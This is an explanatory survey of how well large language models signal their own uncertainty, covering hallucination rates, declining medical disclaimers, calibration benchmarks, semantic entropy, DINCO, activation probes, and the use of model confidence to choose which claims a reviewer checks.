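Developers also publish hallucination rates, which can look very different from guessing rates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a rate of 4.2% and was changed within hours to say 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. A rate this low can be consistent with a guessing rate above 50%. If a model answers 1,000 easy questions, gets 20 wrong and never declines, 2% of its answers are wrong but its guessing rate is 100%. Interpreting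 a hallucination rate therefore requires knowing what the developer divided by.

### The same question every day

Models answer each AA-Omniscience question once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots a fixed set of questions every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff graded the answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of the questions were simple factual ones, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

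The benchmark has five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, and timeliness includes whether it recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. The benchmark therefore covers flags for doubt, missing sources and old information.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. That is better than an earlier trial in 2026, in which, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. But some chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. They were also inconsistent about saying where their claims came from. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England,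 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones.

A model that stated its confidence perfectly could still make these errors, because they come from leaving out a date or a qualifier. It can give last year's benefit rate or a former office-holder's name with high confidence. It can also be rightly confident about a rule that applies only in England, but its statement of that rule is false for a reader in Scotland unless it says where the rule applies.

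In a few cases the answers to a question were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot failed to give a coherent answer. As the report's title suggests, a reader could get a wrong answer one day and a right one the next. Someone who asks only once can't notice this if both answers sound equally sure. Asking again another day is a little like the repeated sampling that some tools use to estimate confidence, but a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model was unsure. The company may have updated the chatbot, or its search tool may have found a different page.

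Twenty-two questions are enough to reveal kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common each kind is. Repeating the questions daily doesn't help much, since a chatbot that misunderstands one rule may make the same mistake 70 times.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Older chatbots often added a disclaimer to their answers about health, such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often newer ones still do. They asked 17 models 500 health questions that people commonly type into search engines, repeating each question three times per model, and searched the answers for such statements.

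| Year of the models | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Sharma and colleagues ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the table compares generations of models rather than what users saw in each year. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. One model also accounts for most of the 2024 figure. Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers, more than twice the rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other eight models from that year averaged little more than 1%. By then, most developers had apparently dropped disclaimers, but Google had kept them in at least one model.

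The search also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. A model that switched from "I am not a doctor" to "ask your doctor" would be recorded as having dropped its disclaimer, so part of the decline may be a change of wording.

For questions about medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in the share of answers with disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for four individual models, which average about 10%. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave very few, but Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin.

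Even when these disclaimers were most common, they gave a reviewer little help in deciding which answers to check. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Answers about medication contain names, doses and combinations that a reader can look up and that can do serious harm if wrong. Disclaimer rates varied with the subject of the question, and Sharma and colleagues did not test whether disclaimers appeared more often on answers that contained errors.

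With images, models seem to have added disclaimers more often in more serious cases. GPT-4 Turbo included one in 34% of its answers about mammograms, and in 52% of its answers about the scans most suggestive of cancer. More accurate models also gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. But newer models were both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, so the two trends could have separate causes, and the correlation may not mean that models grew more confident as they improved.

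A disclaimer also covers the whole answer, so it doesn't show which claims to check first. If an answer contains 25 claims and two are false, "I am not a doctor" applies equally to all 25. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is, because patients may mistake fluent text for professional advice. That is a good reason to show disclaimers to patients, but a professional reviewer who already knows that a model wrote the text loses very little when they disappear.

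In medicine, a more useful warning would be that research hasn't settled the question. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that chatbots almost never answer everyday health questions with "we don't know", even though much of the research behind such questions is thin. A model may have learned everything researchers have published about magnesium and sleep, and the honest answer may still be "we don't know" rather than "I don't know". A reviewer can't resolve this uncertainty by finding a source, because one study may support the claim while the evidence as a whole remains weak.

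### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranks five possible results of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A 2025 version adds a rule of thumb that models should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. In the January 2026 version of a similar document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

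GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on at least half the questions they failed to answer correctly. This may not break these rules, because OpenAI's ranking gives only the order of the results, and the right decision also depends on how much worse one result is than another. Under the same ranking, a model with a 40% chance of being right should decline if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, but should answer if a wrong answer loses only a quarter as many.

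The ranking is clearer about how to guess. It places a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, so a model that guesses with a 40% chance of being right should flag its answer as uncertain. AA-Omniscience can't test this properly because its prompt tells models to give only the answer. Full Fact's criteria are closer to the written rules, since a chatbot can meet them by answering and then adding a caveat.

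Neither company's rule would help with a confident error such as Tomas Verrin's name in the Marrowby briefing. Under both documents, a model should express the uncertainty it has, but the model had almost no uncertainty about that name.

For the same reason, a count of wrong answers can't show how well a model could have flagged them. If asked how confident it was in a wrong guess, GPT-6.2 Astra might have said 30% or 95%. Both errors count the same in the guessing rate, although a check list would catch the first and miss the second. Artificial Analysis asks for a confidence score with every answer in another of its tests, HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 difficult questions, but it reports only accuracy.

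## Benchmark tests: does stated confidence track the truth?

Researchers test how well a model can flag its own errors by asking for a confidence with each answer and comparing both with an answer key. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched how often they were right. The models could also write an answer and then estimate the chance that it was true, although they tended to overestimate it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested chatbots trained further on human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. That training can distort a model's probabilities, but the chatbots' stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated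 answers. On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the estimates. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, even its stated confidence had an error of 0.350. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, were less positive. Meyer and colleagues conclude from such broad evaluations that models are systematically overconfident, that the prompt has a large effect and that there is no single best way to ask.

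Some later models were just as overconfident on hard questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash more than 900 SimpleQA questions and had them give several guesses with a probability for each. The calibration error was 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Their AUROCs were 0.632 and 0.566, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

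### A hundred trivia questions

Two newer models did much better on easier questions. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 100 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, giving a short answer and a confidence in the same reply. In a second message, they asked how likely that answer was to be true. They also asked each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the first. After they dropped one disputed question, about the origin of French fries, DeepSeek had nine errors in 99 answers and Sonnet had eight.

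| Signal | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Confidence asked for afterwards | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three new answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.926 | 0.075 |

Stating a confidence number in the same reply as the answer took the least computation, and those numbers ranked the answers very well. Agreement did worst because the models repeated some of their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new answers matched the first. Those four errors alone meant that DeepSeek's AUROC for agreement could be at most 0.78. Even if every right answer had also matched three times, the four errors would have tied with the right answers, and a tie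 counts half, which gives 5/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 0.78.

On harder questions, the ranking of the two signals reversed. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin got an AUROC of 0.750 from agreement among ten answers and 0.632 from stated probabilities. One possible explanation is that more samples give finer scores with fewer ties. Another is that models vary their wrong answers more when the questions are hard. No test has separated these explanations, so a reviewer can't assume that either signal is better in general.

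Nine errors are also very few. A tenth error that DeepSeek rated above every right answer would have lowered its AUROC from 0.956 to 0.86. Four repeated errors out of nine are consistent with a true repeat rate of about 14% to 79%. The sample is large enough to show that stated confidence predicts correctness better than chance on questions like these. It is too small to show whether asking in the same reply is better than asking afterwards, especially as the results differ between the two models. It also doesn't settle whether averaging helps, since the 95% intervals for the change in AUROC, Brier score and a third measure all included zero for both models.

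Meyer and colleagues then moved from single answers to claims. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim, and Sonnet compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and lower, but still fairly high, for the contradicted ones, at 0.830. The AUROC was 0.884. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90, so a reviewer who skipped claims at or above that level would have missed it. With only five errors, the AUROC is even less certain than in the trivia test. One more error at the top of the confidence ranking would have lowered it to 0.74.

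### Faulty answer keys

After Meyer and colleagues corrected the trivia scoring, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. Automatic matching had marked 14 of DeepSeek's 100 answers wrong, but four of those were right. It had also marked three of Sonnet's right answers wrong. The matching treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam singles titles instead of eight.

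A correct answer that the answer key marks wrong looks like a confident error. If DeepSeek's four such answers had still been counted as errors, with confidences typical of its correct answers, its AUROC would have been about 0.82 instead of 0.956. Some of the overconfidence in older benchmark results may therefore come from errors in the answer keys.

Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answer that the key marked right still counts as a success. In the biography test, they checked only the 20 claims that Sonnet had marked as contradicted, and they overturned 15 of those verdicts. Since Sonnet made so many mistakes in marking claims as contradicted, it may also have missed some false claims. Only five errors are known, so two or three more would change the result a lot.

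Measured accuracy also depends on the grading rule. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match instead, average accuracy fell by about 11 points on three of their four question sets. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, exact matching would have put accuracy below 5%. The models' answers and confidences were the same under both rules.

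### Same answers, different winner

Kim and Kang tested how much the method of measurement matters. They kept the answers, stated confidences and grades of five open models fixed on four question sets, which gave 20 combinations, and measured the token probabilities of those answers in two ways. The stated confidences had an average AUROC of 0.702. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.568 when read after the bare question and 0.757 when read after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Whether stated confidence did better than token probability therefore depended on the prompt, and in 8 of the 20 combinations the reversal was larger than statistical error could explain. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion.

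Stated confidence similarly depends on how the request for it is worded. In Meyer and colleagues' study, rewording the request moved 4 to 9% of trivia answers across an 80% confidence threshold. At that rate, about two to four claims in a briefing of 40 would join or leave the list of claims to check because of the wording alone. No wording was best for both models. A paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. Asking for the chance of being wrong lowered Sonnet's to 0.909.

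Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. On average, the models gave the reference answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave the right answer less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in 46%. They did give low confidence to absurd answers, such as the reference answer to a different question, which averaged 18%. But changing a correct trivia answer from one accepted form to a more common one raised its confidence by 11 points, about twice the average difference between a right answer and a plausible wrong one.

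When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the right one. This is a serious problem for a check list, which has to find the model's own errors. It also means a threshold tested on a model's own text may not work on text a reviewer pastes in from elsewhere.

### What "probably" means

Models often express doubt in words rather than numbers. "Probably" might mean 60% to one model and 90% to another, which would be harmless if each model used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models do this, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and 11 question sets. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was unsure. For each sentence, they sampled more answers and took the share that did not contradict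 it as the model's confidence. They then defined the meaning of "probably" for each model and question set as the average confidence of the sentences that contained it.

These meanings held up fairly well on new questions from the same set. Depending on the model, a sentence's confidence differed from the average for its hedge by 8 to 16 points. When the average came from a different question set, the difference was 12 to 29 points. Different hedges also often stood for nearly the same confidence.

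The order of most models' hedges was much more consistent across question sets when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the categories. Without that category, the rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, showed no drop. For most models, then, a reviewer can treat a hedged sentence as less certain than an unhedged one, but shouldn't assume that "possibly" is a stronger warning than "probably".

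A model's confidence phrases can be more useful when they are converted to percentages based on how often the model is right when it uses each one. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 choose from phrases that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The calibration error on science questions was 0.148 when they converted the phrases using a survey of 123 people, and 0.028 when they used GPT-4's own record of right answers for each phrase. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the percentages would need to be measured again for each kind of question, so those based on science questions could be well off for local history.

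### Grouping answers by meaning

Other signals avoid relying on a single statement of confidence. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely a model's answers differ in meaning. A tool first samples several answers to the same question. It then uses a language model to judge which answers imply each other, and puts those in one group, so "1998" and "The line opened in 1998" count as the same answer. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, with pᵢ for the share of answers in group i:

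semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Marrowby tram opened, and six answers give 1998, three give 1999 and one gives 2001. The entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.90. If all ten answers give 1998, the entropy is 0, even if the model words them differently. If only six give 1998, the entropy is higher when the other four name four different years than when they all name the same one, a difference that a simple count of matches misses.

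This method works for short answers, but two long briefings almost never mean exactly the same thing, and one score for a whole briefing can't show which of its 40 claims to check. Like other sampling methods, it also misses errors that the model repeats every time.

### Correcting for suggestibility

A model that knows little about a subject may accept whatever a question suggests. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is may give 60% confidence to the claim that Kang was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the confidences should add up to no more than 100%. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin added up one model's confidences in competing trivia answers, the totals were higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly.

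Their method, DINCO, uses these totals to correct the model's confidence:

1. The model answers the question and produces alternatives, such as other birth years.
2. The model rates the answer and each alternative in separate conversations. If it saw them together, it could make the numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which would hide the problem.
3. A small language model compares the alternatives and gives less weight to any that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer.
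4. If the weighted total is above 100%, the tool divides the confidence in the answer by that total.
5. The tool averages the result with the share of newly sampled answers that agree with the first.

If the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985, the total is 150%, so the corrected confidence in 1980 is 60/150, or 40%. If only one of five new answers is also 1980, the final score is the average of 40% and 20%, or 30%, half the original 60%.

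The table compares methods on GPT-4.1's answers to SimpleQA.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer is correct | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO without token probabilities | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCO greatly improves calibration but improves ranking less reliably. Users of commercial models that don't return token probabilities would have to use the version in the last row. Its percentages are closer to the truth than those from simple agreement, but it is much worse at ranking the errors first. On biographies by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, full DINCO halved the calibration error of simple agreement (from 0.162 to 0.076) and left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.771 and 0.767). The extra work could help a reviewer a lot in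 estimating how many errors remain below a threshold, but would help little in deciding which claims to check first.

### A separate question for each claim

In a long text, one error can produce others. If a model gets a person's profession wrong in the first sentence of a biography, it may invent a career to match, and several sampled biographies can contain the same invented career. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) found that a model may still give inconsistent answers when asked about the profession alone. Agreement between whole biographies can therefore hide uncertainty that a direct question would reveal.

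In their method, the model splits five sampled texts into claims. For each claim, it writes up to three short questions, such as "What was this person's profession?", and answers each several times without seeing the text. The model then estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. If the answers often contradict the claim, the tool lowers the confidence it assigns to that claim and, to a lesser extent, to the claims that follow. The tool combines this confidence with the share of the five texts that support the claim.

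Across six models, the procedure's average AUROC on biographies was 0.864, against 0.841 for the best earlier method. On other subjects it was 0.740 against 0.723. Most of the models improved slightly, but GPT-4o did not improve on biographies (0.748 against 0.749). The procedure also takes a lot of computation. For 485 texts by GPT-4o, it produced 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers, and it uses about 47% more tokens than one of the sampling methods it was compared with. The direct questions may be more useful to a reviewer than the small gain in AUROC, since the reviewer can also check them with a search engine or an archive.

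### Reading the model's activations

All these methods use text the model writes or its token probabilities. A probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers inside its layers as it processes text. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to predict from one answer how much 20 sampled answers would disagree with each part of it.

The training data came from an open model, Qwen3-14B, which answered about 20,000 prompts and then gave 20 more answers to each. A language model split the first answer into claims and judged whether each of the other answers supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim. The label for a claim was the number of answers that contradicted it divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. The probe, a small network with about 25 million parameters, learned to find the claims and predict their labels from the activations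 in three of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers. Once trained, it needs no extra samples and adds less than 3% to the time of a single pass through the model.

The probe's scores had an AUROC of 0.939 against these labels, but the labels measure disagreement rather than truth. A better test used 2,000 claims that people had checked, 18.6% of which were false. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues removed the 20% of claims that each method rated least certain and counted the errors among the rest. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many of the errors a reviewer could have found by checking the removed claims.

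| Method | False claims among the remaining 80% | Share of all errors in the flagged 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ probe | 10.5% | 55% |
| Spread of token probabilities | 15.2% | 35% |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 16.1% | 31% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% | 29% |
| Random choice | 18.6% | 20% |

About half the claims the probe flagged were false, so a reviewer checking them would usually have found an error quickly. However, the comparison is unfair to stated confidence and sampling, because both produced one score for a whole answer and applied it to every claim in it. Stated confidence might have done better with a score for each claim.

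Even with the probe, 45% of the errors went unflagged. The probe may have missed some of them because the model repeats them in every sample, and the training labels treat claims repeated that consistently as certain. The probe also needs access to the model's activations and must be trained separately for each model, so it can't be used with most commercial chatbots unless the developer builds one in.

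### Ranking claims within one text

Results that pool many answers can make a list of claims to check look better than it is. Suppose a model writes two briefings of ten claims each. The one on an easy subject has nine true claims and one false, and the model rates every claim at 90%. The one on a hard subject has five true and five false, and the model rates every claim at 50%. Over all 20 claims the AUROC is 0.74, because most true claims are in the easy briefing and most false ones are in the hard briefing. Within each briefing it is 0.5, so the scores don't help the reviewer decide which of its claims to check.

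Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measured both kinds of ranking with a benchmark called SALT. Its tasks, such as multiplying two matrices or predicting the output of code, have long answers that a program can check exactly, which avoids faulty answer keys. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro.

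In comparisons of single items within one answer, such as the numbers in a matrix, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Whole lines were easier to rank than single items. A reviewer might therefore find a suspicious row from a model's scores without being able to tell which number in it was wrong. Token probabilities did better than stated confidence on both calibration and ranking.

Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate, but made their confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models of the same design and size, and also told the ordinary models to work step by step. On average, accuracy rose by 78% and calibration error fell by 61%, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, fell by 23%. Calibration improved because accuracy did. A reviewer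 who switches to a reasoning model may therefore have fewer errors to find, but may be less able to find them using the model's stated confidence.

The errors also came in runs. If 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues changed items in a task that converts a DNA sequence letter by letter, where each letter can be worked out independently. Wrong letters earlier in the answer made the model more likely to get the next one wrong, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. In a biography, a wrong profession could similarly lead to an invented career. A reviewer who finds an error has good reason to read the next few claims closely, whatever their scores.

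SALT tests calculation and copying rather than knowledge of facts, so its figures may not apply to a briefing. Amit and colleagues also ranked scoring methods on two established benchmarks. The ranking matched SALT's fairly well on AIME, a mathematics competition, but poorly on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

### Is stated confidence only rhetoric?

Meyer and colleagues warn that stated confidence may be phrasing learned from human text. People write confidently about capital cities and cautiously about little-known mayors, and a model could copy that pattern without any signal of whether its answer is likely to be right. Several results above fit this explanation. Confidence changed with the spelling of an answer, and it barely separated right answers from plausible wrong ones.

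There is also evidence that models can tell, to some extent, whether they will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before writing an answer, the probability that they would get a question right. Models that learned to do this only on trivia could also predict, to some extent, which mathematics and coding questions they would get right, although their probabilities for those questions were poorly calibrated. The predicted probabilities rose when the prompt included a document that contained the answer. A model could do some of this by recognising hard questions, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different texts. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which the general difficulty of the questions can't explain.

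*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces part of the mechanism behind "I don't know" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some internal features push the model to decline questions by default, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress this default. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known name, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. The same thing could happen naturally if a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact asked about.

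A model's reply can leave out information a reviewer needs, even when its activations contain it. When Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether its statements were correct, it favoured "True" for 93.8% of claims, and the resulting scores were close to chance. The probe got much better scores from the same model's activations.

The AUROC of 0.956 comes from a mixed set of trivia questions, so it is a poor guide to how well the same model would rank the claims in a single briefing. A model whose stated confidence tracked only the difficulty of the subject, not the truth of each claim, could still do well on a mix of easy and hard questions. It would do much worse on 40 claims about one tram line.

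## Selection experiments: asking a model for its weakest items

A reviewer can get a check list from a model in two ways. One is to ask about every claim in a prompt of its own and sort the answers from lowest to highest. For the Marrowby briefing, one of these prompts might be:

> Here is a claim from a briefing: "The Marrowby tram line is 14 kilometres long." How likely is it that this claim is true? Answer with a number from 0.0 to 1.0 and nothing else.

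The other is direct selection, which shows the model the whole list and asks it to choose:

> Below are 40 numbered claims from a briefing. Choose the 8 that are most likely to be false and give their numbers, weakest first. Choose exactly 8, and use only numbers from the list.

Direct selection takes one prompt here, instead of the 40 needed to score each claim separately. It also lets the model compare the claims with each other, but the model has to process a long list at once and count its choices correctly.

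### Six thousand disaster tweets

A 2025 study by dela Cruz and colleagues compared the two methods on 6,000 English tweets about 16 disasters. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models labelled 500 tweets from each of six disasters as useful or not useful for humanitarian aid. They sorted 300 tweets from each of the other ten disasters into five types of information, such as damage to buildings or reports of injured and dead people.

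Each model then looked for the 20% of its labels most likely to be wrong, the share the researchers assumed a disaster manager would have time to check. For direct selection, it picked 20 tweets from a list of 100, 10 from a list of 50 or 5 from a list of 25. The researchers repeated each request ten times, shuffling the tweets each time, and kept the tweets that appeared in a majority of the usable replies.

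The table shows average accuracy over the 16 disasters, calculated from their results. It assumes that the manager corrects every error on the list.

| Model | No review | Random check | Separate scoring | Direct selection from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 76% | 80% | 76% |

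Separate scoring beat a random check in all but one of the 64 combinations of model and disaster, although five of those leads disappear when the figures are rounded to whole percentages. The exception was Mistral on a cyclone in Vanuatu, with 84% against 86% for a random check. GPT-4o was the only model whose direct selection beat a random check for every disaster and list length. For the two small models, direct selection was on average no better than a random check. Llama's figures for direct selection are also doubtful. For an earthquake in California, its accuracy fell from 73% before review to 71% after it, which can't happen with a perfect reviewer if both figures cover the same tweets.

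With GPT-4o, the better method depended on the task. For judging whether a tweet was useful for aid, asking the model for a direct list from 100 tweets beat scoring tweets separately for four disasters and tied for two. For choosing among five types, separate scoring was better for eight disasters and tied for two.

GPT-4o labelled 66% of the tweets about the 2013 earthquake in Pakistan correctly, leaving about 34 errors in every 100. Checking 20 of every 100 tweets at random would correct about 7 errors and raise accuracy to 73%. Checking the 20 on the separately scored list raised it to 87%. Nearly every tweet on that list must have been mislabelled, because 20 corrections can add at most 20 points (the extra point comes from rounding). About 13 errors per 100 tweets remained because the list had no room for them. The gain over a random check was the largest in the study, and GPT-4o's average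 gain was 5 points.

A longer list would have caught more errors, but almost all the models reached 100% accuracy only when the manager checked every tweet, so some wrong labels were among those given the highest confidence.

These results may not carry over to a briefing. The models date from 2024, and they chose labels from a short fixed set instead of writing prose. When dela Cruz and colleagues looked at some of the selected tweets, they found that many contained several kinds of information and could fit more than one category. A model may be good at noticing such borderline cases but poor at noticing an invented quotation, which isn't borderline. No disaster manager took part, and the researchers expect their figures to be too optimistic.

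### Lists of the wrong length, and lists that change

Many replies to the direct prompt were unusable. The models returned too many tweets or too few, or listed the same tweet twice. When they had to copy the full text of each tweet, they sometimes corrected its grammar, so it no longer matched the original. Asking for numbers or short codes worked better than asking for full text or keywords, although the models sometimes altered characters in the codes. Shorter lists generally produced more usable replies.

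The order of the tweets also affected which ones a model chose, even at the setting that makes its output most predictable. dela Cruz and colleagues measured how well a model's choices agreed when the tweets were shuffled, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When GPT-4o chose 20 tweets from 100, alpha ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 depending on the disaster. It was 0.26 for the Pakistan earthquake, so two of GPT-4o's lists typically shared about 8 of their 20 tweets, compared with 4 for lists drawn at random.

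Lists can differ this much and still be useful. With 34 errors in 100 tweets, many different lists of 20 could consist entirely of errors. But if a briefing has only 6 false claims among 40, two lists of 8 that share few claims can't both contain most of them.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, studied why a model's verdict on one item depends on the other items judged with it. They had open models judge harmful comments, grade students' short answers and rate reviews, either one item at a time or in batches of 25. In one example, a small model marked a student's answer correct when grading it alone, only partly correct in two batches and correct again in a third, with high confidence each time. Moving items to new random batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions on comments and student answers for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6 to 15% for four models with 14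 to 32 billion. Star ratings, which were easy to judge, were much more stable.

When a model judges a batch of 25 items, it has read the other 24 and written 11 verdicts by the time it reaches the twelfth. Xie and Alanwar edited the neighbouring texts and the earlier verdicts separately, and found that each changed the model's later decisions. The order of the neighbours and the item's own position affected decisions more than which items were in the batch.

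AUROC barely moved, by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with grading one item at a time. Small shifts in scores can leave the average quality of a ranking intact while moving many items across a cut-off. Xie and Alanwar derive an approximation for this, assuming that the scores are normally distributed:

share of decisions that change ≈ (√(2D) / π) × e^(−h²/2)

Here D is the share of the variation in scores that comes from an item's surroundings, and h is how many standard deviations the cut-off is from the average score. If the list to check is the lowest-scoring 20% of items, h is 0.84. If D is 10%, the formula gives 0.142 × 0.70, or about 10% of all items moving on or off the list. In a list of 20 from 100 tweets, about five tweets would drop out and five others would replace them.

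Shuffling the list several times and keeping the most frequent choices, as dela Cruz and colleagues did, reduces the effects of order and position. But it can take longer than scoring each item separately. In their rough timing for 100 tweets, Llama took 18.4 seconds to score them separately and 3 seconds to pick a list of 20. At that rate, ten lists would take 30 seconds.

### Tied scores

Separate scoring has a different weakness, because models give many items the same score. Suppose a model rates two of 40 claims at 70%, three at 80%, fifteen at 90% and twenty at 95%. A reviewer with time for eight checks takes the five lowest-rated claims and then has to choose three of the fifteen tied at 90%. If three of those fifteen are false, a random choice finds 0.6 false claims on average, and none about half the time. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, so the last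 three checks would go to whichever of the tied claims come first in the text.

Newer models also cluster their confidence scores on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to give a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. Ties among the highest scores do little harm when a reviewer checks only a few of the lowest-scored answers. They matter when the reviewer checks many answers or the model rates almost everything highly.

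Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers a model's confidence scores captured, where 1 means all of it. Using a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 raised this measure slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worse than either of the others.

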